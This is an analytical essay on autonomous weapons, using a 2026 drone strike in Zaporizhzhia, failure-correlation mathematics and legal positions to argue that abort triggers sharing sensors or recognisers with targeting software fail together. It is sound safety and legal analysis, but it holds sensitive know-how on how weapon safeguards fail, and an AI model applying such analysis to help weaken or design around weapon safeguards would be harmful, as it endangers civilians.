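# When a Weapon's Abort Conditions Depend on the Same Perception as Its Targeting

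## What an abort trigger has to perceive

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and it covers land mines as well as drones that run machine learning. Designers can give such a weapon an abort trigger, a mechanism that ends an attack when a stated condition holds, such as when twenty minutes have passed or the vehicle ahead is a bus. The time limit needs only a clock. Telling a bus from an armoured carrier requires a camera and trained software, which may be the same camera and software that identified the vehicle as a target. If they are, one recognition error can start a wrongful attack and also keep the trigger from ending it.

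On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. No pilot was steering it, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer 2026, New York Times). Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and when it got close, its onboard software chose the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

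The findings come from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They found a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip maker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for a link to an operator. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the investigators could see the stored terrain images that let the drone follow landmarks and the code that showed which types of object it would recognise and attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. This is one belligerent's account, and outsiders have only partly checked it. Nvidia confirmed the module from reporters' photographs, but these showed two other drones, and Meduza points out that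 the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the Times article.

None of these reports describes an abort trigger, and none attributes the deaths to a recognition error. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Zaporizhzhia strike is therefore not a known case of targeting and abort sharing a failure, but the drone's list of sensors is short enough to consider which of them an abort trigger could have used.

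Without the camera, the drone would have few inputs for an abort condition. The computer has a clock, so a time limit would work. A drone of this kind would normally carry a barometer and motion sensors for its autopilot, though the reports list neither, and its battery voltage gives a rough measure of the flying time left. Position is harder to determine without the camera. In an interview the day after the strike, which appears in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that AI-equipped Molniyas have no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation and find their way from the camera image. If that holds for the Zaporizhzhia drone, even a ban on crossing a line on the map would have depended on the camera, as would any condition about the petrol station or the people beside it.

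### Abort conditions by what they sense

The drone is a weapon agent, a weapon whose software selects actions, including attack, based on what it senses. Neither weapons law nor military doctrine has a standard list of abort conditions for such weapons. The table sorts the obvious candidates by the equipment each one needs. Its entries are based on ordinary engineering and do not describe any fielded weapon.

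| Condition for aborting | Sensor | Model | Does targeting use it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit has passed | Clock | None | No, beyond a common computer and power supply |
| Altitude is outside a set band | Barometer or radar altimeter | None | Flight control does; target recognition usually does not |
| Fuel or battery is below a reserve | Fuel gauge or voltage sensor | None | No |
| Weapon has left its permitted area | Satellite receiver, motion sensors or camera | None with a satellite receiver; image matching with a camera | The camera, if the weapon navigates by sight |
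| Target is of the wrong class | Camera, infrared, radar or sonar | Recogniser | Yes, often the very same output |
| Civilians are present | Camera or infrared | Recogniser for people, plus some basis for judging who is a civilian | The sensor almost always, the recogniser often |
| Target is surrendering | Camera, over several seconds | Recogniser for posture and gesture, plus an interpretation of both | The sensor; the gesture model would be an addition |

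A recogniser is a model that turns sensor data into a judgement such as "tank" or "person". The last three conditions need one, and an abort that depends on such a judgement about what something is can be called a semantic stop. For time, altitude and fuel, the software only compares a reading with a limit. The area boundary is an intermediate case. It depends on the drone's position rather than on what an object is, but a drone that navigates by sight still needs a camera and a model to work out its position.

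Target class is the easiest semantic condition to perceive, but the label is only a proxy for the target's legal status. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from objects that are military only because of their use, location or purpose. A tank stays a military objective from launch to impact. A utility truck borrowed by soldiers is one only while they are using it, and the ICRC warns that a weapon built to strike such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. Even a perfect truck recogniser would not prevent this, because the two trucks look alike.

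To abort when civilians are present, the software has to detect people and then determine their status. A detector can only return the classes it was trained on. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone was a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. If "person" was not among those objects, the recogniser could not have identified the people by the wall as people. Determining status is harder because it can depend on motive, which no sensor measures. The ICRC gives the case of a civilian taking weapons from a military base, who keeps legal protection if the motive is private gain and loses it if the aim is to help the enemy.

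Recognizing surrender depends on reading gesture and context. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder the rifle and fire. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC concludes that a weapon working from general target profiles cannot reliably interpret such signs, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An abort trigger for surrender would therefore need a model that anti-vehicle targeting does not, running on images from the same camera that targeting uses.

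### From one image to the trigger

Suppose a drone with orders to destroy armoured carriers is approaching a bus at dusk. The targeting software and the abort trigger can both lose the same information as soon as the camera captures the scene, because dusk dims the view for any camera pointed at the road, and a smear on the lens would degrade the image for all the software that uses it. Software then shrinks the frame to the size the recogniser accepts. This may reduce a person from six pixels tall to two, and no later step can recover the lost detail.

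The small frame goes into the recogniser, which returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Beskrestnov told NV that the AI Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, a publicly available detector. Such a network looks for all its classes in one pass, using mostly the same internal layers, so it doesn't examine the scene separately for carriers and for people. If it labels the bus a carrier, every later step that relies on its output uses that label. A designer can give the trigger its own recogniser, but both recognisers may have been trained on the same pictures, with the same gaps.

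Next, a tracking program links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a position and a speed. Targeting and the abort trigger can share this program too, and a label from an early, distant frame can stay with the object after the view has improved. The policy, the software that decides what the weapon does next, compares the object with the target profile and steers towards it if it matches. The trigger tests its own condition and either does nothing or commands the drone to turn away. If the same engineer wrote the same mistaken profile into both, that mistake is enough to make them agree. Even a correct abort command depends on hardware that the attack is also using, including the processor, battery and control surfaces.

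An abort trigger that uses the targeting recogniser's own output can't stop an attack on the same frame that prompted it, because the policy attacks only when the label is "carrier" and the trigger aborts only when the label is something else. The trigger can act only if the label changes later, for instance because the drone has come close enough for a row of windows to show. This is useful because images improve as the drone gets closer, but it doesn't correct an error that persists throughout the approach.

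In safety engineering, a channel is one complete path from sensing to a decision to stop or continue. Here the targeting software, which should reject a bus, is one channel, and the abort trigger is another. A demand is an occasion on which the weapon should abort, and a miss is a channel's failure to call for an abort on a demand. A false abort is an abort of an attack that met all the conditions set for it, and the user loses a weapon and perhaps the target. If both channels fail to reject the bus because they used the same wrong label, that is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes two safeguards fail in the same way on the same occasion. If failures are independent, knowing that one channel missed does not change the chance that the other did. The probability of a joint miss depends on how close a design comes to this independence.

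Coverage is the share of the policy's dangerous errors that the trigger catches, and it is separate from independence. The twenty-minute limit is largely independent of the recogniser because the two fail for unconnected reasons. But it catches hardly any misidentifications, since the drone can hit the bus in minute five.

### What has to "become apparent"

The semantic conditions come from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Under this rule, attackers must call off or pause a strike once it "becomes apparent" that its target is no military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must do the same once it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC also considers this duty customary law. It wants strict time and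 area limits for a different reason, which is to ensure that an assessment made before launch still holds when the weapon strikes.

A recogniser could supply part of the information needed to apply Article 57(2)(b), but only a small part of what is needed to judge whether harm would be excessive. It might count the people inside the blast radius, but the expected harm must be weighed against the military advantage, which depends on the state of the wider battle and does not appear in any image.

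The article does not specify to whom the fact must become apparent. The ICRC holds that it must be apparent to people, because commanders and combatants, not machines, make the legal determinations. They must use information from all sources reasonably available to them, up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution alone. Most autonomous weapons in service allow human judgment during the attack, since an operator watches almost all of them in real time and can break it off. A drone without antennas cannot exchange information with its operators after launch, so only its onboard systems can stop the attack. The ICRC paper raises the question of how far a user may rely on features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse.

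Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees with the ICRC about the timing of a related duty, the one in Article 57(2)(a)(i) to verify that a target is a military objective. The ICRC would have the user settle the lawfulness of every possible strike at activation. Sari replies that the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so it cannot be fulfilled until that person or object has been identified. On this account, verification consists of gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and singling out the individual target. If Sari is right, part of this work takes place in the weapon while it flies, and it is hard to see how Article 57(2)(b) could be different, since nothing can become apparent about an object that has not yet been singled out. A faulty recogniser then supplies bad information and,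 where the only sign of reliability is the network's own score, also supplies the assurance that the information is good.

In the case of the bus, nothing becomes apparent. The trigger receives the label of a permitted target with a high score, so its abort condition is false. It works as designed, and the attack goes ahead. Evidence against the label has to come from a source the error has not affected, such as a closer frame, a different kind of sensor or a human observer. There may be no such evidence even after the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that when drones fly through jamming with no pilot input, nobody can verify afterwards what they saw or targeted.

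If "becomes apparent" is read literally, the less a weapon can recognise, the less often it would have to abort. The ICRC's reading partly addresses this by requiring users to understand, before activation, how the sensors work, how darkness or weather affects them and what errors to expect. On that reading, anyone who employs a weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain is making an indiscriminate attack. This test concerns what the user knew about the recogniser at launch, and the weapon in flight still has no second source of information about the bus.

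## How shared perception turns two safeguards into one

A second source of information about the bus helps only if it is sometimes right when the targeting software is wrong. The drone hits the bus only if the targeting channel, which ends in the policy's decision, and the abort trigger both fail. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system because one working channel is enough, and nuclear power stations use it for emergency shutdown. Most of the theory comes from reactor protection and aircraft software. Applying it to a weapon's perception is an inference, though the basic formula holds for any two channels.

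### The chance that both channels miss

Let pA be the probability that the targeting channel misses on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the same probability for the trigger. Let A equal 1 when the targeting channel misses and 0 when it does not, and define B in the same way for the trigger. The product A × B is 1 only when both miss, so the probability of a joint miss is the average of that product. Covariance is by definition the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Rearranging the definition gives:

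P(both miss) = pA × pB + cov(A, B)

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives this formula for two finished programs. It treats a finished program as failing on a particular input either every time or never, so the only random element is which input comes next. A recogniser with fixed settings normally behaves the same way each time it processes the same image. If the failures are independent, the covariance is zero and the probability that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Otherwise, the covariance equals the correlation between the misses times √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)).

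Suppose a weapon approaches 1,000 buses, ambulances and other objects it should not attack, and that targeting and the abort trigger each miss 2% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which allows 0.4 wrongful attacks on average. If the trigger takes its label from the targeting recogniser, the two always miss together, and all 20 attacks go through. If they use separate recognisers whose misses have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0059. Adding this to 0.0004 gives a joint miss probability of 0.0063, or about 6.3 wrongful attacks.

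Even a correlation of 0.3 lets through about sixteen times as many wrongful attacks as independence would. When misses are rare, the product of the two miss rates is tiny, so nearly all the joint misses come from the covariance. This also limits how much better recognisers can help. If both miss rates fall to 1%, the number of wrongful attacks falls from 0.4 to 0.1 with independent channels, but only from 6.3 to 3.1 with a correlation of 0.3.

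Suppose that two otherwise unrelated recognisers use one camera, and that 5 of each channel's 20 misses are the same 5 cases, in which the image lacks the necessary detail, as with the bus at dusk. If their other misses are independent, about 5.2 wrongful attacks get through, and no improvement to either recogniser can bring the number below 5. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention a comparable weakness in aviation. Airbus has long used separately developed programs in its flight controls, but the software that filtered spikes out of the A330's angle-of-attack readings had no such backup, and a poor algorithm in it led to an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008.

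### Scenes that are hard for every recogniser

Separate cameras and separate software do not guarantee independence either. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why, using a model of programs that different teams write to the same specification. The model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs such teams might produce. A randomly drawn program fails on input x with probability θ(x), which later writers call the difficulty of the input.

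If two teams work without any contact, their programs are independent draws, and the probability that both fail on a given x is θ(x)². But the system's designers don't know which x will come next, so they need the average of θ² over all demands. That average equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty:

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs that fail independently on each given input still fail together more often across inputs than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.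 The excess arises because a tail on one coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely, which makes a tail on the other coin more likely too.

Suppose that 5% of scenes are hard, such as a bus at dusk behind a row of trees, and that a typical recogniser misses 30% of these and about 0.53% of the rest. The overall miss rate is still 2%, because the hard scenes contribute 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% and the easy ones 0.5%. Both recognisers miss a hard scene with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so the hard scenes produce 0.05 × 0.09 × 1,000 = 4.5 wrongful attacks, and the easy scenes add only 0.03. Even if the two recognisers were developed separately, they would let through about eleven times as many wrongful attacks as they would if their misses were statistically independent.

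The size of this effect depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, which designers seldom know. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on this variation, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. Under that assumption, a majority vote would need seventeen programs to reach a failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues add that estimating θ for a new project would take many separately developed programs, all run on the same inputs. Training many recognisers is cheaper than hiring many teams, but networks that one company trains on one set of pictures sample only a narrow part of the population of possible recognisers.

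### Accuracy on the policy's mistakes

The trigger matters only after the policy has accepted a wrong target, and these occasions are not representative of all demands. In the example with hard scenes, the policy makes 20 errors in 1,000 demands, 15 in the 50 hard scenes and 5 in the 950 easy ones. Hard scenes are therefore 5% of the demands but 75% of the policy's errors. The trigger misses 30% of the errors in hard scenes and hardly any in easy ones, or about 4.5 of the 20. Its miss rate is therefore 23% on the policy's errors, compared with 2% over all demands.

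This selection effect is another form of the Eckhardt-Lee result. Littlewood and colleagues write the probability that one program fails, given that the other has failed, as its ordinary failure rate plus the ratio of the variance in difficulty to the average difficulty. With the numbers above, that is 0.02 + 0.206, or about 0.23. All the triggers in the table have the same 2% miss rate.

| Relation between the two channels | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands | Coverage (share of the policy's errors caught) |
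|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4 | 98% |
| Separately built, with 5% hard scenes | 4.5 | 77% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 6.3 | 69% |
| One shared recogniser | 20 | 0% |

A manufacturer who tests any of these triggers on a random sample of demands will report 98% accuracy. To estimate coverage, the testers have to run the trigger on the policy's errors, and a sample of 1,000 demands contains only about 20 of them. Ranking two designs by coverage instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A trigger that misses 10% of demands independently of the policy lets through 2 wrongful attacks, while the separately built trigger, with a 2% miss rate, lets through 4.5.

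Littlewood and Rushby note that a one-out-of-two system, in which either channel can trigger the safety action, may act more often when it should not. Here, that means aborting valid attacks. If each channel wrongly rejects 2% of lawful targets, a shared recogniser loses 20 of 1,000 valid attacks, while two independent channels lose almost 40. A user who cares more about hitting the target than about the safeguard therefore has a reason to prefer the shared design.

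### Methods with different hard scenes

In the Eckhardt-Lee model both programs come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. They let each program come from its own method of development, with its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

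P(both miss) = pA × pB + cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the scenes that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two channels then fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose the policy uses a daylight camera and the trigger uses an infrared sensor. Again, 5% of scenes are hard for each sensor, and each misses 30% of those. The hard scenes may differ, since dusk degrades the camera's images and sun-heated ground degrades the infrared sensor's. If no scene is hard for both, about 0.2 wrongful attacks get through, half as many as with independent channels. If half of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the infrared sensor, about 2.4 get through. With complete overlap, the number returns to 4.5. This overlap matters more than the number of differences between the two designs. Two recognisers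 can differ in code, supplier and network type and still have the same hard scenes.

Negative covariance does occur. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a study of programs for nuclear reactor protection in which the experimenters could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults caused joint failures far more often than they would have if the faults were independent, and others far less often. In the pairs with strongly negative covariance, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong together. A weapon designer might aim for the same pattern with an abort trigger that errs towards reporting people who are not there. It would seldom miss people who are there, but it would cause many false aborts.

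Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system in advance. They also warned that a more diverse second channel can be worse if its own failure rate is too high. In this example, a fully independent trigger loses its advantage over the second camera-based recogniser once it misses more than about 23% of demands. Another option is to make one channel so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this kind of "possibly perfect" channel.

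### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. Its advocates expected separately written programs to fail independently, and the experiment tested this with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

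Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same 1,000,000 random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%.

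Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of these, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The test statistic z, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies from that prediction, was 100.51. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

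The faults Knight and Leveson found resemble the hard scenes of the Eckhardt-Lee model. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle at the chosen point equal to either 0 or 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults appeared at both universities. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave answers that Knight and Leveson called surprisingly similar.

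Majority voting still helped: Littlewood and colleagues report that systems of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some of these trios did worse than the better single programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they tested, and said that N-version systems might just be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. The experiment supports the idea that separate developers make mistakes in the same places, but it used handwritten geometry programs, so it gives no estimate of the correlation between trained recognisers.

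Critics of the Knight and Leveson experiment objected mainly to how the programs were produced. The critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a founder of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They called the project a small classroom exercise, with a six-page specification, no required development method and too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed to their own six-program experiment at UCLA, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical. Nearly five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

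Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, lower than in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, and that those experiments had also used students. They thought the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, left less room for the programs to differ. Their most important point was that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low number of identical faults is weak evidence that joint failures are rare. The UCLA papers reported no statistical test of independence. A later NASA study of 20 programs, with Kelly among its researchers, ran such a test and also rejected independence.

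Bishop suggests, on more technical grounds, that the launch problem may have been close to a worst case. Its logic combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong value for one condition has no effect on the result while another is true. Even unrelated errors in different programs therefore show up on the same inputs, which he estimates could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. But the NASA programs had little logic of this kind, and their average trio still failed only four times less often than a single program. Bishop also reports later projects in which stricter specifications and testing left fewer shared faults. The critics were therefore probably right that a better process helps, but it has not made independence a safe assumption.

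The result also holds for programs written by AI systems. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 48 programs by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of 1,000,000 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a given circle, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419, so voting removed the rare, individual errors but not the common one.

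Joint failures also become more frequent on difficult inputs, as the Eckhardt-Lee model would suggest. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 72% did. A vote among five solutions gave 44% of the improvement it would have given if their failures had been independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model.

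## The view that only simple limits can be independent

If programs written by separate teams, and even by separate AI models, keep failing on the same inputs, a weapon designer has reason to doubt that a second recogniser will be independent of the first. One response is to stop relying on recognition for the abort. On this view, an abort that depends on recognition will always be unreliable in some of the same scenes as the targeting software, so people should use autonomous weapons only where such an abort is unnecessary. They would choose a type of target that seldom changes its legal status, a place with no civilians, and a period short enough that neither is likely to change. The weapon itself would abort only on a time limit or a map boundary, which may be simple enough to check completely.

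No single author defends this whole position. The legal part comes from the Red Cross, which does not discuss whether abort triggers fail independently. The technical part comes from work on nuclear reactors and aircraft, and the connection between the two parts is an inference.

Some arithmetic supports this view. In the earlier example, a weapon approached 1,000 objects it should not attack, and its targeting software missed 2% of them, leading to 20 wrongful attacks unless a trigger stopped them. If the user picks a setting in which the weapon meets only 10 such objects, the expected number falls to 0.2 without any semantic stop. That is half the 0.4 that remained with a fully independent second recogniser. The comparison assumes that the miss rate stays at 2% and that the user is right about the setting.

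### The limits the Red Cross wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the others by type of target, by duration, area and scale of operation, and by situation, allowing them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them in time, and where necessary the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

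The ICRC's main reason is that users must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, before they know which object will trigger a strike, or when and where. Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes to assess. A commander can think through what a weapon might hit if it searches for tanks for ten minutes over an empty valley, but nobody could do the same for a weapon that searches for vehicles all day over a city.

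The ICRC believes the weapon cannot make the assessment instead, because judgements about a person's legal status "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae". Changes in an object's use raise a similar problem. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature.

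Most armed forces already stay close to these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The ICRC fears that this practice is eroding as armed forces put AI into targeting and invest in loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. It adds that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy can hack or deceive them.

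Only some of the limits are simple to engineer. A clock can enforce the time limit, and positioning equipment can enforce the area. No instrument on the weapon confirms that the setting is free of civilians, so that limit depends on the user's judgement before launch. The limit on target type still depends on a recogniser in flight, so it does not protect a bus that the recogniser labels a carrier. The ICRC responds that the permitted target types are easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For example, a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is less likely to respond to a merchant ship. This lowers the error rate without adding a second safeguard.

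### A channel that may be perfect

The technical argument grew out of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Littlewood and Rushby write that one of them worked in the early 1990s on how to assess its protection system. The system has two channels, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody could plausibly claim that a program this large had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. It is simple enough that its designers might claim it has no design faults at all. A regulator might not accept this claim as certain, but might accept it as very probable.

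Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail on a demand, however long it ran. They leave out hardware breakdowns, which engineers can estimate separately. Let pA be the probability that channel A misses a random demand, as before, but let pB now be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand it would miss. Then:

P(both miss) ≤ pA × pB

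The proof has four cases, since A either misses the demand or doesn't, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The system can fail only when A misses and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still work on that demand, but the proof assumes the worst case, in which it misses whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A misses and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is the same on every demand, so knowing it does not change the chance that A misses the next one. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

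The same step would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because a demand that B misses is more likely to be a hard one. Knowing only that B has a fault somewhere gives no such information about the current demand. The bound therefore does not assume that the two channels fail independently, and the designers do not need to know how difficulty varies between scenes.

Suppose the targeting channel misses 2% of demands and there is a 1% chance that the abort trigger is imperfect. The bound is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or an average of at most 0.2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands, compared with 4.5 for the separately built recognisers in the earlier example. That average combines a 99% chance that the trigger is perfect and no wrongful attacks occur with a 1% chance that it has a fault and up to all 20 demands missed by the targeting channel lead to wrongful attacks. Every weapon of that design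 would have the same fault, so a larger fleet does not spread the risk.

The 0.01 is the probability that the trigger is imperfect, not the rate at which it misses demands. A trigger that misses 1% of demands is certainly imperfect, so its pB is 1 and the bound becomes 0.02 × 1, the same as for a weapon with no trigger.

### When an assessor's doubts are correlated

The proof treats pA and pB as known, but assessors can only estimate them, and doubts about one channel may raise doubts about the other. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, assessors see A fail in a test and wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which would lower their confidence in B as well.

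Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood or misunderstood the requirements. If they understood them, pA is 0.01 and pB is 0.001. If they misunderstood them, pA is 0.03 and pB is 0.019. The averages are still 0.02 and 0.01, but the average of the two products is 0.00029, which is 45% more than the product of the averages, 0.0002.

Littlewood and Rushby propose to put all such worries into one number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that a common fault makes the system certain to fail, so the bound becomes:

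P(both miss) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates when there is no common fault. C covers shared sensors as well as misunderstood requirements. For a well-designed system of the reactor type, the suggested values are 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB. The result is about 0.00002, half of which comes from C. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, because they always have some doubt about the top-level requirements.

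In the weapon example, a C of 0.001 raises the bound from 0.2 to 1.2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 demands. Most of the remaining risk comes from what the two channels share, such as a processor, a battery or a mistaken requirement, so further work on the trigger's logic would do little to reduce it.

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a later method that needs no judgement about how the doubts are related. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts, so someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.02 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01 can be at least 85% confident that the joint miss probability is below 0.0002.

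### Why a recogniser of civilians does not qualify

Littlewood and Rushby look for three kinds of evidence to support a claim that a channel is perfect: a formal specification that captures the safety need, a proof that the software satisfies it, and tests with no failures. If this evidence is strong, they consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible. One failure in the final tests disproves the claim, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel.

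A timer could meet this standard. Its specification is one sentence: if 1,200 seconds have passed since activation, command an abort. The software has one relevant input, and a proof can cover every possible value of that input.

A recogniser of civilians has no complete specification. Its input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can write down which of all possible images show a civilian. Developers instead supply labelled examples, from which the network generalises. Testers can try more examples, but these do not define the right answer for the remaining images. Researchers can prove narrower properties of some networks, such as that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a given photograph will alter its label, but such a proof holds even if the label is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby similarly note that a valid proof of correctness for ordinary software does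 not guarantee perfection, because the specification itself may be flawed. A specification for recognising civilians would also have to cover facts such as motive, which no image contains.

A more immediate obstacle is that person detectors miss some people in tests, so their pB is already known to be 1, and including them does not lower the bound.

Recognisers may still be useful as abort triggers, since they may catch most of the policy's errors. But to show that they do, the designer has to know how much overlap there is between the scenes that are hard for each channel, and the possibly perfect channel was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. The bound therefore shows only that recognisers cannot get this kind of guarantee, which is a weaker claim than this view makes. It leaves open how independent they can be in practice.

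### What a perfect timer does not catch

The two channels of a reactor protection system guard against the same danger, and they can detect it through different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. A timer and a targeting recogniser guard against different dangers. The timer may stop every attack that lasts too long, but it will always miss a bus wrongly targeted inside the permitted area in minute five. Its pB for wrong targets is therefore 1, however simple its code. Multiplying the recogniser's 0.02 by the timer's 0.01 would combine probabilities about two different kinds of demand.

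A timer does reduce the number of wrongful attacks by shortening the flight. Suppose the weapon could fly for an hour and met the 1,000 objects at a steady rate. A twenty-minute limit would remove two-thirds of the encounters and cut the wrongful attacks from 20 to 6.7. This is close to the 6.3 that remained with a second recogniser whose misses correlated at 0.3 with the policy's.

If lawful targets also appear at a steady rate, however, the limit removes two-thirds of them as well, and the share of attacks that are wrongful stays the same. That share falls only if the risk grows during the flight. This might happen if the user has checked the road just before launch and traffic may return later. The ICRC's time limit addresses this kind of change.

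In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the rate of dangerous failures is at most d × (C + PA × PB), where d is the rate at which demands arise. Limits on time, area and setting reduce d, but reducing the part in brackets requires better targeting software or a second channel that responds to a wrong target.

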